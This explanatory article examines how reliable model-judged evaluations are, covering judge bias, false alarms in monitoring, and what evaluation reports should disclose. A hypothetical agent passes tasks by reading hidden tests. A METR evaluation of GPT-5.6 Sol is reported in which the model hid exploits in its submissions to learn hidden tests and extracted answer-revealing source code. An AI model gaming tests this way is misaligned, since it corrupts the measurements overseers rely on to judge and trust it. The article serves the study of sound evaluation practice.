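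Most results would not meet the requirements for a public ranking. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) describes a commercial leaderboard that ranks a model on a task only if the 95% interval for its average score is no wider than ±0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This rule excludes 74% of the model-task combinations Fronset measured. A narrow interval doesn't rule out a biased judge, so Fronset also keeps a table of 468 measured judge biases.

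### A nightly test, a choice of assistant and a launch

Suppose the retailer's engineers run the judge every night to check whether the day's changes broke the assistant. They first need to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Scale AI, a company that uses model judges to compare agents, found that identical tests could give results 10% to 15% apart from one day to the next. The retailer's score is steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when nobody has changed anything. The difference between two nights then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so an alert for any fall of more than 4.2 points would cause about eight false alarms a year.

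The judge's leniency is the same every night, so it doesn't trigger the alert, but it hides small declines. If the judge passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the score shows only half of any real change in quality, so quality has to fall by more than 8 points to trigger the alert. The retailer can use the score to catch serious breakages.

The same judge is less useful for choosing between assistants. Suppose it gives the related assistant 78% and the unrelated one 74%, but passes 40% of the first assistant's bad answers and 20% of the second's. Correcting each score for the judge's error rates on that assistant gives 76% and 77%, so the 4-point lead disappears. The retailer should use the raw scores only to compare versions of one assistant, and only while staff labels show that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

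The retailer needs a corrected score to decide whether to launch. Suppose a later version scores 90% on 5,000 conversations, and the launch threshold is 88%. Staff label 200 more of its answers and pass 174 (87%), while the judge passes 182 (91%). Subtracting the judge's 4-point excess from 90% gives 86%. If the judge and the staff disagreed on 16 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so the true rate could be above or below 88%.

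The retailer should therefore postpone the launch. Having two people grade another 800 answers would take 80 hours and reduce the margin to about ±2 points. If the estimate stayed at 86%, the top of the interval would be just below 88%, and the retailer would know that the assistant isn't ready.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Suppose the retailer also published a ranking of coding agents on its 200 old bugs. Agent A passed 170 and Agent B passed 150. Reviewers then read the transcripts and find that 50 of A's passes came from reading the hidden tests, while B got all of its passes without cheating.

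| Treatment of the 50 passes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 85% | 75% |
| Leave them out | 80% | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 75% |

Agent A leads by 10 points under one rule and trails by 15 under another. Leaving out the 50 passes would favor A if it cheated mostly on the hardest bugs, because its average would then come from easier ones. The retailer should withdraw the ranking, block the agents' access to the hidden tests and run both agents again.

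METR (2026) had a similar problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a human. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, or extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

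| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the top of the standard method's 95% interval is only eight times the bottom, so the choice of rule for scoring cheating matters more than chance. The rule can also change how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A time horizon of 270 hours would look far better, although a fair comparison would apply the same rule to the other models' cheating.

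None of the three figures is a good measure of Sol's ability, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success treats finding an answer as the same as writing the software. The tasks also take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far outside the range they can measure.

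METR was still right to publish all three. Readers given only the 11.3-hour estimate would not have known how much it depended on METR noticing the cheating, since each undetected attempt would have counted as a success. The 270-hour estimate alone would have led them to greatly overestimate what Sol could do honestly. Readers also have different needs, since a company that wants reliable software cares about honest work, while a security team may care about anything the agent can achieve, including by cheating. Someone may quote the larger number alone, so both figures belong in the same sentence.

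METR instead based its conclusion about risk on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores, so METR's conclusion also depends on OpenAI.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the retailer's judge monitors 20,000 live conversations a month for seriously misleading statements, and 20 conversations contain one. The judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 200. Staff then spend 11 hours reading 218 flagged conversations, and only 8% of these contain a real failure, even though the judge classified 99% of all conversations correctly.

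*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Over six months, its evaluators flagged 140,000 failures, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. Once, a provider's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to establish that the product hadn't changed.

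The team made three changes to 21 evaluators. It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator. It softened the rubrics so that judges would ignore borderline cases and isolated lapses. One old rubric failed any reply with three or more phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and deserved. Most evaluators now also run the judge three to five times and flag a reply only if every run fails it.

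| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 0.6% | 49% |
| Planted severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73% to 100% | 100% |

Precision improved greatly, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because reviewers used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags and checked all the later ones by hand. Confirmed failures rose even though the evaluators flagged far fewer replies. The new judges may be better at finding real failures, but the first review may also have dismissed some. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new ones. It did not deploy five other evaluators, which checked whether replies followed long sets of instructions, because they still flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases.

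The retailer could replace its monitoring setup in a similar way. Suppose the new version catches 15 of the 20 misleading conversations and wrongly flags 10 others. Staff now read 25 flags in a little over an hour, and 60% are right, but the retailer misses five failures instead of two. Staff can use some of the saved time to read conversations on which the runs disagreed, which MagicSchool records at a lower priority. But MagicSchool's software stops as soon as one run passes a conversation, so if the first run misses a failure, staff won't find it among the disagreements.

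Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, tested judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions with planted failures and found that combining different judges worked better than running one judge repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to judge more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so an alert threshold that suits one judge may produce too many or too few alerts with another.

### What planted failures cannot show

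MagicSchool's evaluators caught all 570 planted failures, so they could still detect obvious cases after the changes. But the team had excluded borderline failures. It also required evaluators in the most serious category to catch every planted case before deployment, so their perfect result was partly due to how they were selected.

Requiring every run to flag a failure has little effect on obvious failures but can hide subtle ones. If a single run flags a severe failure 99.9% of the time, five runs will all flag it 99.5% of the time. If a single run flags a subtle failure 70% of the time, three runs will all flag it only 34% of the time, and five runs 17%.

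Planted cases also can't show how many failures the evaluators miss in real use, because the team chose the number and type of cases. Some sets are small, and an evaluator that caught all 12 of its cases could still have a true detection rate as low as 73.5% on similar ones. Some of the models that generated the cases also serve as judges, which is another dependency.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They accept the risk of missed failures because a separate system moderates conversations in real time, and they say the rule requiring unanimous failure would be wrong for that system.

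### What a report should disclose

A reader who did not take part in the audit needs enough information to decide whether the score suits their own purpose. A report on a model-based evaluation should include:

1. The judge's exact name and version, and the dates on which it ran.
2. The full judge prompt and everything else the judge could read. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave high ratings to 97.5% of known-correct answers when they had the answer key, but to only 73.3% without it.
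3. The judge's relationship to each target, including a shared developer, training on the judge's outputs and use of the judge to select versions.
4. The number of missing verdicts for each target, the reasons, and how the score treats them.
5. The judge's false-pass and false-fail rates for each target, measured against human labels, with confidence intervals.
6. The people and models that wrote the questions, reference answers and scoring code.
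7. Anyone who could edit, delay or block the report.
8. Where the evaluator keeps the raw outputs, for how long, and who can read them.
9. The results under any other reasonable scoring rule that would change the conclusion.

METR's evaluation of Sol illustrates the seventh item. It opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

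### How official guidance and Google's method compare

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July guidance on that draft. A companion post from Canada's industry department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, focuses on disclosure.

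In October, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported Google's method for auditing the judge itself. The method has three parts: grading the same output several times to measure consistency, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using several judges. The table compares the international network's guidance, ISED's post and Google's method, as Lagonsin describes it, with the list above.

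| Item | International network | ISED | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's name and version | Partly: model version and scoring settings | Yes | Omitted |
| Prompt and other input | Partly: prompt templates and judge logs | Partly: the prompt | Omitted |
| Relationship to each target | Omitted | Partly: the evaluator's ties to the developer | Partly: warns of family bias |
| Missing verdicts | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
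| Human-label results by target | Partly: one overall check | Partly: extent of human checking | Partly: one overall check |
| Who built the test | Partly: how its makers built and validated it | Partly: how and when its makers built it | Omitted |
| Who could edit the report | Omitted | Partly: conflicts of interest | Omitted |
| Where raw outputs are | Partly: keep full logs | Omitted | Omitted |
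| Results under other scoring rules | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

Some of these omissions are reasonable, because Google's method is not a reporting standard and the network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. But an evaluator could follow all three and still publish a false ranking, since none requires separate error rates for each target.

ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every result, but this advice has a similar limit. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. That interval covers only chance variation in the questions, not a judge's errors.

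Google's third step also gives less assurance than promised if teams substitute agreement between judges for human review, because judges can agree on the same mistake. Human labels are more informative. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that a correction based on a small amount of human-labelled data reduced the maximum error to 1.2%, about half that of the best group of 14 models.

Full disclosure can also damage an evaluation. ISED recommends withholding dangerous material, details of successful attacks, and test questions that developers could train on, while giving trusted parties more detail than the public. It also recommends disclosure in proportion to the system's potential impact, so a nightly test may need only a complete log.

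The same approach works for the held-out judge, whose name the retailer has to keep from its supplier. The retailer can give the name and raw verdicts to the auditor, state in the public report that it has withheld them, and publish both when it retires the judge.
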